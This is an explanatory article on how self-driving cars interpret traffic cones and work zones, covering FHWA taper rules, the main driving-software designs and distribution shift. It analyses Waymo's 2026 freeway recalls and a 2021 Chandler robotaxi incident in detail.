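# How self-driving cars learn what traffic cones mean, and how they cope with unfamiliar roads

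## What a row of cones means, and how a driving system takes it in

A self-driving car uses its own sensors and software to steer, brake and choose its path. Engineers distinguish automated driving systems, which do all the driving within set limits without a human supervising, from driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a person watches the road and stands ready to take over. Both rely on roads being predictable. Lanes follow the paint, and a street that was open yesterday is nearly always open today. Roadworks disrupt this pattern for anywhere from an hour to a year. A crew can use a row of cones to close a strip of asphalt that is sound, empty and clearly painted.

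Human drivers mostly cope with roadworks, though not always safely. *WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on planning paths through them, cites 891 deaths in US work zones in 2022. Software has trouble for a different reason. A cone is one of the easiest things on a road to describe, but the description leaves out most of what a driver needs, because whether a lane is open depends on where the cone stands and what else is near it. In 2026, driverless taxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, drove onto freeways that crews had closed.

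### How a crew closes a lane

A work zone is a stretch of road where construction, maintenance or utility work changes where vehicles may drive. Temporary traffic control is the set of cones, drums, barriers, signs, arrow boards and people that replaces the normal layout during the work. The US standard is the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices for Streets and Highways*, which the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) publishes and every state must adopt. Its Part 6, *Temporary Traffic Control* (2023), covers details such as the height of a cone and the position of a worker's free hand.

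A freeway work zone usually has four areas. The first is the advance warning area, where, at the recommended spacing, the farthest of three signs stands 5,140 feet, almost a mile, before the road changes. In the transition area, cones or drums move traffic out of its normal path. The activity area holds the work itself, and the termination area lets traffic back. The activity area often includes a buffer space, a stretch of closed road that FHWA advises crews to keep free of equipment and work so that a car that strays has room to recover. At 65 mph the suggested length is 645 feet. This matters for driving software because a crew that follows the manual can leave a closed lane looking completely clear for several hundred feet.

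FHWA requires cones to be mostly orange and made of a material that won't damage a car that hits them. They must be at least 18 inches tall on slow roads by day and at least 28 inches on freeways or at night. Drums are bigger (36 inches or more) but also light and deformable. FHWA recommends them partly because they look like "formidable obstacles" and so command respect. Concrete barriers do stop cars, but FHWA advises against using them for the slanting row that merges traffic out of a lane, except on slow city streets, so that row is nearly always made of soft objects.

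An arrow board is a black panel of lamps, on a trailer or a truck, that flashes an arrow or a row of chevrons towards the open lane. It is normally used with signs and cones. But when the work moves along the road, a board on a truck may replace the cones, so some lane closures have no cones.

Flaggers are workers who control traffic by hand, using a paddle with STOP on one face and SLOW on the other. A flagger halts traffic by turning the STOP face towards it and raising the palm of the free hand. To release a waiting queue, the flagger turns the SLOW face towards it and beckons. Without the beckoning, the SLOW face means that moving traffic should slow down. Software therefore has to recognise the flagger's gestures as well as the word on the paddle to understand the full signal.

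### The taper, worked out

A taper is a slanting row of cones or drums that moves traffic out of a lane that is closing. For a merging taper, where two streams of cars must share one lane, FHWA recommends a length of at least L feet:

L = W × S, at 45 mph and above

L = W × S² / 60, at 40 mph and below

W is the width in feet by which the taper moves traffic sideways, usually one lane. S is a speed in mph, which can be the posted limit, the speed that 85 per cent of drivers stayed under before the work began, or the speed the engineers expect. A second recommendation is that the distance between cones, in feet, should not exceed the speed limit in mph within a taper, or twice that number along the straight row that follows.

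These figures are current and come from the manual's 11th edition, dated December 2023. Revision 1 to that edition took effect on 5 March 2026, and FHWA described it in the Federal Register (2026) as minor technical corrections and editorial changes. The only technical correction to Part 6 listed in FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition, Revision 1 Supplemental Summary of Changes* concerns a section on sign messages. California's transportation department, Caltrans (2026), repeats the spacing rule in its own edition. The taper formula is not new, since the Maryland State Highway Administration's *Taper Length Criteria Table* (2003) gave the same lengths for a 12-foot lane.

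| Speed | Taper length for a 12-foot lane | Widest cone spacing | Cones | Sideways shift from one cone to the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 125 ft | 25 ft | 6 | 2.4 ft |
| 40 mph | 320 ft | 40 ft | 9 | 1.5 ft |
| 45 mph | 540 ft | 45 ft | 13 | 1 ft |
| 65 mph | 780 ft | 65 ft | 13 | 1 ft |

Take the last row. A 12-foot lane at 65 mph needs 12 × 65 = 780 feet of taper. Cones 65 feet apart divide that into 12 gaps, which takes 13 cones counting both ends. A car at 65 mph covers about 95 feet a second, so it passes each gap in about 0.7 seconds and the whole taper in a little over eight. (The 0.7 seconds holds at every speed, because the gap in feet and the speed in mph are the same number and the units cancel.)

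The row of cones marks a path as forbidden without physically blocking it. A car is about 15 feet long and the gaps are 65 feet, so at walking pace it could turn in between two cones without touching either. If it drove straight on, it would hit several, because the row moves sideways only one foot per gap. A car six feet wide that kept to the middle of the closing lane would knock over about half a dozen cones one after another, but they are designed not to damage it. Past the taper, where the cones may stand 130 feet apart, drifting across the line is even easier.

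Because the cones are so widely spaced, sensors never detect a taper as a continuous surface. Software receives a handful of small, separate objects, the farthest 780 feet beyond the nearest, and has to infer the line that joins them. The number of objects also depends on the jurisdiction. Under *Tapers* (2011), a rule in Washington State's Administrative Code that took effect that year, devices in a taper stood 40 feet apart at speeds from 50 to 70 mph, which would increase the example's 13 cones to about 20.

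### Why a single cone settles nothing

A cone in a car park has no definite meaning. Somebody may have left it there or may be saving a space. In *ROADWork Dataset*, Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues (2024), who labelled thousands of photographs of American roadworks, give a cone in a car park as an example of a roadwork object that does not make an active work zone. They counted a zone as active only if the objects stood on a road or sidewalk where a vehicle or a pedestrian could travel. About 80 per cent of their images met this definition. The team had picked the other images because they too seemed to show roadworks, but the cones, drums or signs in them did not clearly mark an active zone.

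The FHWA manual defines what cones do in a row, but not what one cone means. A row can lead traffic from one lane into another, divide opposing streams, or keep cars away from a trench. The same 13 cones can close a lane on one road and, on a two-way road with half its width dug up, lead drivers into the lane that normally carries oncoming traffic. Following the cones is correct there, although driving in that lane would normally be dangerous and illegal.

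Gaps are ambiguous too. Crews place striped barricades across the full width of a road that is closed to everyone. Where residents still need access, they usually leave part of the road open and add a sign about local traffic. Residents may drive through the opening but drivers taking a short cut may not, even though both see the same scene. Cones can also be out of date or out of place. FHWA requires crews to remove devices as soon as practical once they are no longer needed, and advises them to guard against cones that wind or passing traffic might shift, which suggests that drivers often meet both problems.

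Old lane lines can remain visible when they no longer apply. On short jobs, crews may leave lines that contradict the temporary path and emphasise the new path with cones. Drivers then have to follow the cones rather than the lines.

### Two designs of driving software

Driving software has two basic designs, which builders often mix. The older one is modular, with a chain of separate programs that usually rely on a stored map. A perception module turns camera images and laser range measurements into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a degree of confidence. A prediction module forecasts where the other road users will go. A planning module chooses a path and a speed.

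In this chain, a cone first appears as an entry in the object list. If the system detects all 13 cones in the taper, it has the positions of 13 objects to avoid but no record that the lane is closed. A further step must join the entries into a boundary and mark the lane as closed on the map. Prediction also depends on this step, because a program that still treats the lane as open will predict that a neighboring car will go straight when its driver is about to merge.

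Sahu and colleagues describe two ways engineers have built the missing step, and how each can go wrong. One system follows the map, the painted lanes, or the edge of the work zone, depending on what it detects. Its rules are easy to inspect, but it has to choose the right guide to follow, and hand-written switching logic may fail on a layout its designers did not foresee. Another method groups nearby work-zone objects and draws a convex hull around each group, the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. If cones line both sides of an open corridor, a single hull can enclose both rows, and the software then reports the corridor as blocked.

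The case for a stored map is strong, but roadworks are the map's weak point. Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, argued for maps in Robohub's *Robocars driving when the map is wrong* (2015). A company can build a map from several passes in different lanes, process it with as much computing power as it likes, have people check the doubtful parts and then test the result with one more drive. A car working out an unknown street in real time can do none of this. Templeton granted that construction makes maps wrong, but thought the danger small because a car's sensors would detect cones whatever the map contained, and the car "is not going to just plow into them". He saw the remaining question as where the car should go once the lanes had changed.

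When soft markers such as cones are 65 or 130 feet apart, a car can avoid every one it detects and still end up in the closed lane. To stay out of the lane, it has to treat the line between the cones as a boundary. Templeton was right that a car needs no map entry to avoid an object, but he wrongly assumed that a list of objects would also be enough to determine where the car shouldn't go.

The second design replaces most of the chain with one neural network that takes in sensor data and outputs a path. Nobody writes a rule for cones. During training, the network receives recorded scenes and the paths a driver took through them, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until its paths resemble the driver's. A cone enters as a patch of orange pixels. It affects the path only to the extent that such patches, in such arrangements, were associated with particular paths in the training data.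 This design has no hand-built grouping step that could fail, but engineers can't look up in the software whether the lane counts as closed.

BoundaryFormer, a network built by Sahu and colleagues, falls between these extremes. From a single camera image, it produces lane boundaries, work-zone boundaries and several possible paths, each as a third-order polynomial, a smooth curve described by four coefficients. A conventional route planner then picks the path that fits the destination. Sahu and colleagues gave work-zone boundaries a separate output because the edge of a work zone need not follow any painted line.

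### Limits on where the car drives, and help from a distance

Each company limits its system to an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times of day in which it intends the system to drive itself. Excluding work zones from that domain would leave most of the original problem unsolved, because the car would still have to recognise that it was approaching one. A crew can set up a work zone on a permitted freeway between two trips, and Sahu and colleagues point out that closures may be missing from the car's onboard maps.

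The other safety net is remote assistance, in which people at a distance answer queries from a driverless car or suggest a path, usually without steering it. Templeton's Robohub essay outlines an early version of the idea, in which an empty car that can't confidently choose a path sends a picture, a 3-D scan and some low-resolution video to a help station. A person there draws a path for the next 100 metres, and then for the 100 after that.

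He also estimated how rarely even this would fail. Suppose that road authorities log 99 per cent of construction zones in advance, that 90 per cent of the cars that come first to an unlogged zone carry a passenger who can help, and that 99 per cent of the empty ones have a data connection. Then a car would meet one zone in 100,000 with no warning and no help. If it can handle all but one in a thousand of those alone, it gives up in one zone in 100 million. Templeton invited readers to change the numbers, but the estimate's main weaknesses are in its assumptions. Multiplying the numbers treats the failures as independent, though an unlogged night closure in a remote place could easily defeat several safeguards at once. More seriously, every safeguard after the first depends on the car detecting that it is unsure, and a car whose software has classed the closed lane as open will not send anyone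 a picture.

### Distribution shift and the long tail

Both designs learn at least part of what they do from examples, and a learned model is most reliable in situations like those it learned from. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model trained on and those where it is used. It takes two forms, which are easier to distinguish with some notation. Let x be the system's input and y the right action. The training examples follow a joint probability P(x, y), which factors into P(x), how often each input occurs, and P(y | x), which action is right given that input.

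When inputs are unfamiliar, P(x) changes: the scene looks new, but the rules are the same. Ghosh and colleagues found many such differences within one country. Barriers, vertical panels and tubular markers look different from city to city, police cars carry local designs, and work vehicles vary with the job. A model trained in one city may fail to detect the devices used in another.

When a familiar input calls for a different response, P(y | x) has changed. Ghosh and colleagues note that work zones often suspend the usual traffic rules and replace them with others, which may themselves change over time. They show a sequence in which a worker holds up a STOP sign, then turns it to SLOW as a truck passes. Almost everything in the picture stays the same, but the correct action changes from waiting to driving on.

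A coned-off lane is often both at once. The arrangement of cones may be new to the system, but it has seen the lane lines, open asphalt and map entry millions of times, and the action that was always correct for them is now wrong. By definition, P(y | x) has not changed if x includes the whole scene, cones included; only x is new. But a trained model does not weigh everything in x equally. If cones were rare in its training and lane lines were common, its path will depend mostly on the lane lines, and the right action given the lane lines has changed. The barricade with the gap for residents is a clearer case of a change in P(y | x), because the right action there depends on something that no camera records.

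Tests tend to cover unfamiliar inputs better than situations where the car should act differently. Sahu and colleagues built most of their data in CARLA, a driving simulator. They used 137,749 frames from two towns as familiar data and held back 11,729 frames from four others to test how a model copes with streets it has not seen. This is a sound way to guard against a model that has only memorised its streets. But the held-back towns use the same nine kinds of work-zone object, and cones mean the same thing in all of them, so the test shows how a model handles new places much more than how it handles new devices or new rules.

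Work zones also belong to what engineers call the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. If there were 10,000 kinds of odd situation, for example, and each came up once in ten million miles, a car would still meet one about every thousand miles, and nearly always a kind it had not met before. Real work zones vary in a similar way. Ghosh and colleagues counted 62 kinds of graphic and 360 kinds of wording on the temporary signs in their images. FHWA provides many typical layouts, but acknowledges that they do not cover every situation and advises engineers to adapt them to the site. The datasets researchers use to train driving models contain few examples of work zones. Ghosh and colleagues report 19 driven sequences with work zones in nuScenes, a widely used dataset.

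### Where the meaning can come from

A driving system can learn what a coned-off lane means in four ways. People can label photographs, outlining each cone and noting whether the work zone is active, which teaches a model to recognise them but not how to respond. In imitation learning, a model trains to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations, so it can learn to merge as they did even if nobody has written down what the cones mean. Engineers can program the written rules, such as the taper formula or the flagger's signals, which are exact wherever the crew has followed them. Or someone can send the car a message. In a 2024 draft of the *California MUTCD 2026 Edition*, Caltrans notes that messages from roadside equipment can complement a vehicle's own recognition by reporting that a work zone is there. This helps only if someone has sent the message, and if it reports only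 that a zone is present, the car must still find the open lane.

### Not recognised, misinterpreted or outweighed

Suppose a driverless car reaches the 780-foot taper at night and ends up in the closed lane. Any of three different faults could have caused this.

The system may not have recognised the cue because the cones were dirty or half hidden, or because the detector found them too late or with too little confidence to pass them on. In a modular system, the recorded object list would then contain few cones or none.

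Alternatively, the system may have recognised the cones but misinterpreted them. All 13 are in the list, correctly placed, and the planned path bends slightly to avoid each one, but the system still treats the lane as open. Misinterpretation can also cause needless stops, as when the system detects every cone correctly but the rubber-band method merges two rows into one blockage.

The system may also have interpreted the cones correctly but given more weight to another goal. Many planners score each candidate path by adding up weighted penalties for things like delay, harsh braking, closeness to other vehicles and entering a closed lane, then choose the path with the lowest total. If entering a closed lane is just one penalty among several, the planner will still choose a path through the closure when every other path has a higher total. This is sometimes the right choice, since a driver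 should hit a cone, which is made soft for this reason, rather than a person. At other times, an engineer has set the weight for entering a closed lane too low, and the car drives into a work space to avoid a detour.

The distinction matters because the failures need different fixes. More photographs of cones may fix a failure of recognition but won't correct a badly chosen weight. A stricter penalty for closed lanes doesn't help if the car has classed the lane as open, and it strands more cars if they mistake open corridors for closed ones.

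It is also hard to apply from outside. A bystander's video shows where the car went but seldom why, and companies rarely publish the object lists and penalty scores that would explain it. If the system is a single network, the task is harder even for its builders, because there may be no intermediate record to check. An output like BoundaryFormer's helps somewhat. If the network draws the work-zone boundary in the right place and then draws a path across it, recognition probably didn't fail. This is weaker evidence than a planner's log, because a network can draw the boundary correctly but give it little weight when choosing the path.

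## Waymo's robotaxis on closed freeways, 2026

A recall is one of the few times a driverless-car company has to explain publicly why its cars went wrong. Waymo filed two in 2026 over freeway lanes that crews had closed. The main source for the first is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a standard form that Waymo filled in and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, published. Waymo owns the whole fleet, and the recall consisted of new software and changes to how the company runs its service, with no car going back to a workshop.

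Waymo's robotaxis started using California freeways only in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

### Phoenix in April, the Bay Area in May

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone. The same thing happened five more times on 19 April. Waymo told NHTSA that its cars "did not recognize" the signs. It also described the zones as pre-planned, so whoever scheduled them could in principle have warned Waymo.

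Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had introduced what it called operational mitigations, including "improved awareness and response to freeway closures". Waymo didn't tell the regulator when it lifted the restriction, or whether the restriction had applied outside Phoenix. Four weeks later, its cars were driving on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area.

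On 18 May, seven cars there drove between the widely spaced cones that closed the lane beside them and entered lanes where crews were working. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had found the root causes. Waymo stopped freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, as reported in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

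Elliot Slade and his fiancée were in a Waymo that month, going home from San Mateo to San Francisco. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, he said the trouble began near a merge, where "one lane was gone" and other cars were crowding in. In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, he said the car first tried to merge into other lanes, then "went through the cones and then sped up straight away". A highway patrol car chased it, with someone shouting at it to stop. The Waymo eventually left the work zone, took an exit and drove into a residential neighborhood.

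Waymo's Safety Board considered the matter on 1 June and asked for more information. On 8 June it decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles whose fifth-generation driving system could use freeways without a human driver. Waymo reported that 100 per cent of them had the defect, which was in their software, whereas a recall for a faulty part often includes cars without a bad one.

### Two causes and an "and/or"

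In its filing with NHTSA about the defect, Waymo said its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed because they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failed to recognise the zone, or both. The form has a separate line for the cause, which Waymo left blank.

If the system failed to recognise the zone, it may have missed the cones, or it may have detected them all and still classed the lane as open. Waymo's phrase about other hazards is less ambiguous and describes a planner that gave another goal more weight than staying out of the closure.

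The "and/or" may be a lawyer's caution, but the causes can also be hard to separate in principle. Suppose that a planner scales the penalty for entering a closed lane by how confident the system is that the lane is closed. (Waymo has not published its planner, so this is only an illustration, with invented numbers.) Let p be that confidence, C the penalty for driving in a lane that is certainly closed, and H the penalty of the best path that stays out, which might involve braking hard or squeezing between two cars. If the path through the cones has no other drawback, the car takes it whenever

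p × C < H

With C = 20 and H = 10, the car enters whenever p, its confidence that the freeway is closed, is below 0.5. If p is 0.4, engineers could rightly blame either recognition or priorities for the car's entry. A better detector would have reported 0.9 and kept the car out (0.9 × 20 = 18), but raising C to 50 would also have kept it out (0.4 × 50 = 20). If p is only 0.1, the car still enters with C at 50, because 0.1 × 50 = 5, which is below H. Changing the priorities therefore does little unless the system at least partly recognises the closure.

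The Phoenix events look like failures of recognition or interpretation, because Waymo mentioned only signs that its cars did not recognise and no competing hazard. For the seven Bay Area cars, Waymo cited both unrecognised signs and competing hazards, but did not say how many cars each cause applied to.

In Slade's account, the car tried to merge, found no room and then went between the cones, which fits the idea that avoiding other traffic outweighed the closure. The acceleration fits less well, because a system that had identified the lane as closed and entered it as the lesser evil should have driven slowly. Speeding up suggests that the software treated the lane beyond the cones as open freeway. Both faults may have occurred, one after the other, or the software may have had no instruction to drive more slowly in a closed lane. Slade was frightened and watching from the back seat, and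 neither broadcaster established that his ride was one of the seven.

### The remedy, part by part

Waymo's first version of the form, submitted to NHTSA on 17 June, only outlined the remedy: software to avoid construction zones and detect when a car was inside one, with some extra operating procedures. The 2 July version contains more detail.

Waymo improved its software's recognition of freeway construction zones, but did not say how many closures the old software had missed or how many the new software missed in tests. Software tuned to detect zones more readily will also detect some that aren't there, for example when a truck passes carrying a stack of cones. A false detection on an open freeway might make the car brake in front of fast traffic.

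The new software also ranks construction zones higher relative to other freeway hazards, which Waymo didn't name. If those hazards include vehicles merging alongside, a car that would once have driven through the cones to avoid them should now slow down or wait in the queue. That is nearly always the better choice, except when driving through the cones is the only way to avoid a serious crash.

Another change reduces the car's speed when the system detects that it "may be" in a construction zone. Acting before the system is certain makes sense, because slowing down unnecessarily usually does much less harm than hitting a worker. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so halving the speed cuts the distance to about a quarter. The same detection triggers an improved response to authorised emergency vehicles, which might have helped the officers chasing Slade's car.

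All of these software changes depend on the system recognising signs of a closure. If it classes a closed lane as open freeway, the new ranking has no effect, and the car does not slow down or behave differently around patrol cars. The changes help in doubtful cases, where the system has some evidence of a closure but previously did too little in response.

Waymo's operational changes depend less on what the car detects. The company said it had improved how it identifies pre-planned construction zones and keeps cars out of them. This could have prevented the Phoenix events if Waymo had accurate schedules for those closures. It does not help with closures that are unrecorded or set up at a different place or time than scheduled. Waymo also made its remote assistance staff better able to help a car that has entered a freeway construction zone. It did not explain how staff would know the car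 was there if its software had not detected the zone.

### October and November

Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return of public rides on 29 July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) names Phoenix as the first city. The 25 June and 29 July dates are both right if the cars drove without public riders in between.

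Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more did so on 9 November. These figures come from the papers for a second recall, 26E086, as summarised in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report on the same papers in the Vietnamese daily Tiền Phong, says that in the eight earlier cases the system failed to correctly identify lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles, and that the three cars on 9 November drove into a construction area marked with cones.

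On 6 November, before those three, Waymo had already narrowed the conditions in which its system could operate, to make such entries less likely. It added further limits after 9 November, and by 11 November it had stopped all the recalled vehicles from driving on freeways as an interim remedy. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, more than in June, and includes Waymo's sixth-generation system as well as the fifth.

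Waymo filed the recall papers on 19 November, along with a separate recall over police hand signals at intersections. It was still developing a final remedy for the closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rivers also reported no final remedy on 30 November.

By then, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, had barred Waymo from operating or testing them on any of the state's freeways. It did so on 11 November, and the order became public six days later. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones with workers, vehicles and equipment present. It told CBS News that the November incidents had occurred despite a prior restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over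 similar incidents in May.

The department could target freeways alone because of rules it had adopted on 28 April. Sierra Daily News reported that these rules let it limit a fleet's size, locations, speed or the weather conditions it drives in when public safety requires it. The ban has no end date and will stay in place until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

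Waymo went further than the order required and suspended freeway rides in all five areas that had them, by then including Austin. It kept its service on city streets and continued freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, welcomed the ban and called it "more of a firm hand than we've seen before." He told the *New York Times* that he expected the loss of airport trips to hurt Waymo most, according to WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

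The DMV and Waymo's recall papers give different dates for what may be the same incident. The DMV cited three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, dated this to 5 November in a statement reported by Kelety (2026) in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The recall papers list three cars on 9 November. There may have been two incidents, with the 5 November cars among the earlier eight, or there was one incident and one of the dates is wrong. The DMV's remark about a prior restriction would fit 9 November well if it referred to Waymo's limits of 6 November, but it could also refer to the freeway pause in May.

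### The police traffic break

The other incident in the DMV's order happened during a traffic break, not at roadworks. In a traffic break, officers use patrol cars to slow or hold traffic while someone clears a hazard ahead. The California Highway Patrol was running one to remove debris from northbound Interstate 280 in San Francisco when a driverless Waymo moved to get past. Groveman dated it to 6 November, as did Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, which drew on the local broadcaster NBC Bay Area.

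Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a passenger's video in which the Waymo edges towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitates. An officer then swerves a cruiser into the gap. Rivers adds that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder. Freedom Bunker describes the car as "speeding past stopped traffic", which is hard to reconcile with the hesitation unless the two accounts refer to different moments. The Highway Patrol confirmed that several officers had used their vehicles to block the car, which then stayed back with the other traffic.

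In a traffic break, patrol cars close a road without cones or signs, so a self-driving car can recognise the closure only from how officers are driving them. The Waymo evidently detected the patrol cars, since it did not hit them. It may have misinterpreted them as slow vehicles to overtake, or it may have recognised the blockade but given more weight to making progress. Its hesitation is consistent with either explanation.

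This incident also shows a limit of the June remedy. Waymo had improved the response to emergency vehicles when the system detects that it may be in a construction zone. Officers holding back traffic on an otherwise normal freeway don't meet that condition, so if the new behaviour worked as Waymo described it to NHTSA, it may never have switched on.

### Did the fix generalise?

Waymo acted against these incursions three times in 2026, and its cars entered closed lanes again each time. The seven Bay Area cars did so about four weeks after Waymo began responding to the Phoenix events. The autumn cases began at least three months after the June software reached the fleet, and the 9 November cases came three days after the new limits.

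The cues changed from signs at a ramp in Phoenix to a row of cones in the Bay Area, and in the autumn cases they included patrol and construction vehicles. Such failures would be expected if each repair worked for the closures that had prompted it but only partly for others. But unfamiliar cues can't explain every failure, because the cars on 9 November entered a zone marked with cones, as the cars in May had. The June software therefore did not reliably handle even the kind of marking that had led to the recall.

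Freeways were supposed to be the easy roads for driverless cars, as McLaren notes in Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026). They have no crossings and few pedestrians, and a lane that looks open nearly always is. That regularity makes closures harder to learn, because the training data contains very few examples of a clear, well-painted lane that cars must not use. At freeway speed, a car also has little time to correct a mistake.

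None of this shows that the June software was useless. A system that had passed thousands of closures correctly could still produce 11 failures, and so could one that failed at most of the closures it met. To measure the improvement, one would need the number of closures the cars approached before and after the update. Call these numbers n₁ and n₂. The 13 entries in April and May and the 11 in October and November then give

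new failure rate / old failure rate = (11 / n₂) / (13 / n₁) ≈ 0.85 × n₁ / n₂

If the cars met as many closures in the autumn as in the spring, their failure rate per closure fell by about 15 per cent. If they met ten times as many, it fell by 92 per cent, and the update was a large success that still left a serious problem. If they met half as many, the rate rose by about 69 per cent. The cars probably met more closures in the autumn, since Waymo expanded its service area in Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego in August. But neither Waymo's filing on the spring events nor the reports on the autumn recall include a count of closures passed correctly.

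Waymo's cars were back on freeways from late June, but the incident count in the second recall starts only on 1 October. If there were no incidents before then, the update may have worked well for three months until something changed, such as the routes, the season's roadworks or a later version of the software. If Waymo left out earlier incidents, the comparison above overstates how well the update worked.

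Even with the right totals, the incidents would not be independent. Every car runs nearly the same software, so when one misjudges a closure, the next is likely to do the same. Of the 24 incidents listed in the two recalls, 15 happened on three days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. If the cars in each group met the same closure, the software failed at about a dozen places, repeatedly at three of them, and neither Waymo's staff nor an automatic warning from the first car stopped the others in time.

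### Waymo's safety record

Waymo replied that none of the freeway incidents had caused a collision or an injury. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported the same about the 13 spring events. That makes 24 entries without a crash, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. Even if each entry had a 12 per cent chance of ending in a collision, or roughly one in eight, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 24. The uncertainty is greater still if groups of cars met the same closure under the same conditions.

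Luck in how the work zones were laid out may have helped. At 65 mph, a car crosses the recommended buffer of empty road ahead of the work in less than seven seconds. Whether a car enters a work zone without harming anyone depends a good deal on where it enters, how soon it leaves, and where the workers are standing.

Waymo also claims that, over the miles its cars have driven without a human behind the wheel, they have had 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause injuries (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). If they are correct, these figures matter a great deal for whether robotaxis make roads safer overall. But they are weak evidence of how the cars handle closures, which make up very little of the driving. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 runs through or beside a closed lane. Even if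 a car were a hundred times as likely to crash there as elsewhere, its overall crash rate would rise by only about 1 per cent.

Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told the television station KGO that the data show automated vehicles are safer than human drivers. He also thought they could identify everything on a road and still, "many times", fail to understand the context. Both can be true, because a fleet can avoid most of the crashes that tired or distracted people cause and still handle closed lanes worse than an ordinary driver would.

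Crash totals, on the other hand, can overstate the risk from Waymo's cars. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 up to 19 November. Because these figures don't account for the miles each company drove, Waymo's share mostly reflects how much larger its fleet is than its competitors'. In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymo cars tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road, but an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the company's crash rate per million miles was falling.

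## Cones on city streets: cars that stop and cars that drive in

Driverless cars had trouble with cones on city streets years before Waymo's cars entered closed freeways. Some stopped and blocked the road, and one drove into a site that workers had marked off.

### Chandler, May 2021

On 6 May 2021, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 347*, a driverless Waymo van in Chandler, Arizona, was about to turn right onto a multi-lane street, but cones closed the lane it was going to enter. The passenger, Joel Johnson, who regularly filmed his Waymo rides for YouTube, recorded the 41-minute trip, so outsiders know far more about this failure than about most others like it.

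*Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse*, a CNN report published by ABC 17 News, gives the fullest account of the video. The van paused at a stop sign instead of turning. It then completed the turn but soon stopped, blocking part of a lane. Four minutes later it backed up slightly and blocked more of the lane, and other drivers crossed a double yellow line to get around it. A construction crew removed a cone from its path, but the van did not move.

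A few minutes later, the van drove off while a Waymo employee was telling Johnson over its audio system that roadside help was coming. "Are we moving?" the employee asked. The van stopped among more cones farther down the road, and a roadside assistance vehicle caught up with it. As the human driver approached, the van pulled away again for a short distance. The driver then got in and finished the trip, and Johnson arrived about 20 minutes late.

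The BBC's *Waymo self-driving taxi confused by traffic cones flees help* reports that the van drove away from roadside staff twice, but Autoblog (2021) and CNN report that it first moved off before anyone had reached it. The employee's surprised question fits their version better.

Autoblog also printed Waymo's statement that the van had detected an unusual situation and asked a remote specialist for more information. Waymo said the remote team "provided incorrect guidance", which made it hard for the van to resume its route, but that the van operated safely until roadside assistance arrived. This account leaves out the van's last movement, just as its rescuer was approaching.

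The system seems to have detected the cones. It registered something unusual and requested help, as its designers intended, and things went wrong after that. Waymo declined to tell CNN what guidance the specialist gave, so it is unclear why the van stayed put once a cone was gone. It may still have been trying to follow a path the specialist had suggested, or waiting for another answer.

The sudden departures are easier to explain, because the software would resume the trip if it found a usable path, unless someone had told it to wait for a driver. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of South Carolina, was surprised that nobody had sent a command to hold the van in place. He saw poor coordination between the vehicle, the remote staff and the crew on the road.

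Waymo still gives its remote staff a limited role. In February 2026, Futurism reported, its safety chief told US senators that the staff's guidance is "just one additional input" and that the vehicle always stays in charge of the driving. This protects passengers if a remote worker suggests a path into a trench. It also means the car's software has to reconcile a person's advice with its own sensor data, which it did badly in Chandler.

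Templeton's Robohub estimate of how rarely a car would give up did not account for wrong advice from remote helpers. If one answer in a hundred were wrong, those errors alone would leave about as many cars without usable help as the missing data connections he did include. Templeton also expected a passenger to help by pointing to the right path on a screen. Johnson had no such control, and the Waymo employee encouraged him to stay seated with his belt on.

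Johnson, who had taken 146 Waymo trips, defended the company and complained that people were ignoring his 53 other videos, in which the service worked well. His record is good evidence that ordinary rides went smoothly but, like Waymo's overall crash figures, little evidence of how the cars handle closed lanes.

### A cone on the bonnet

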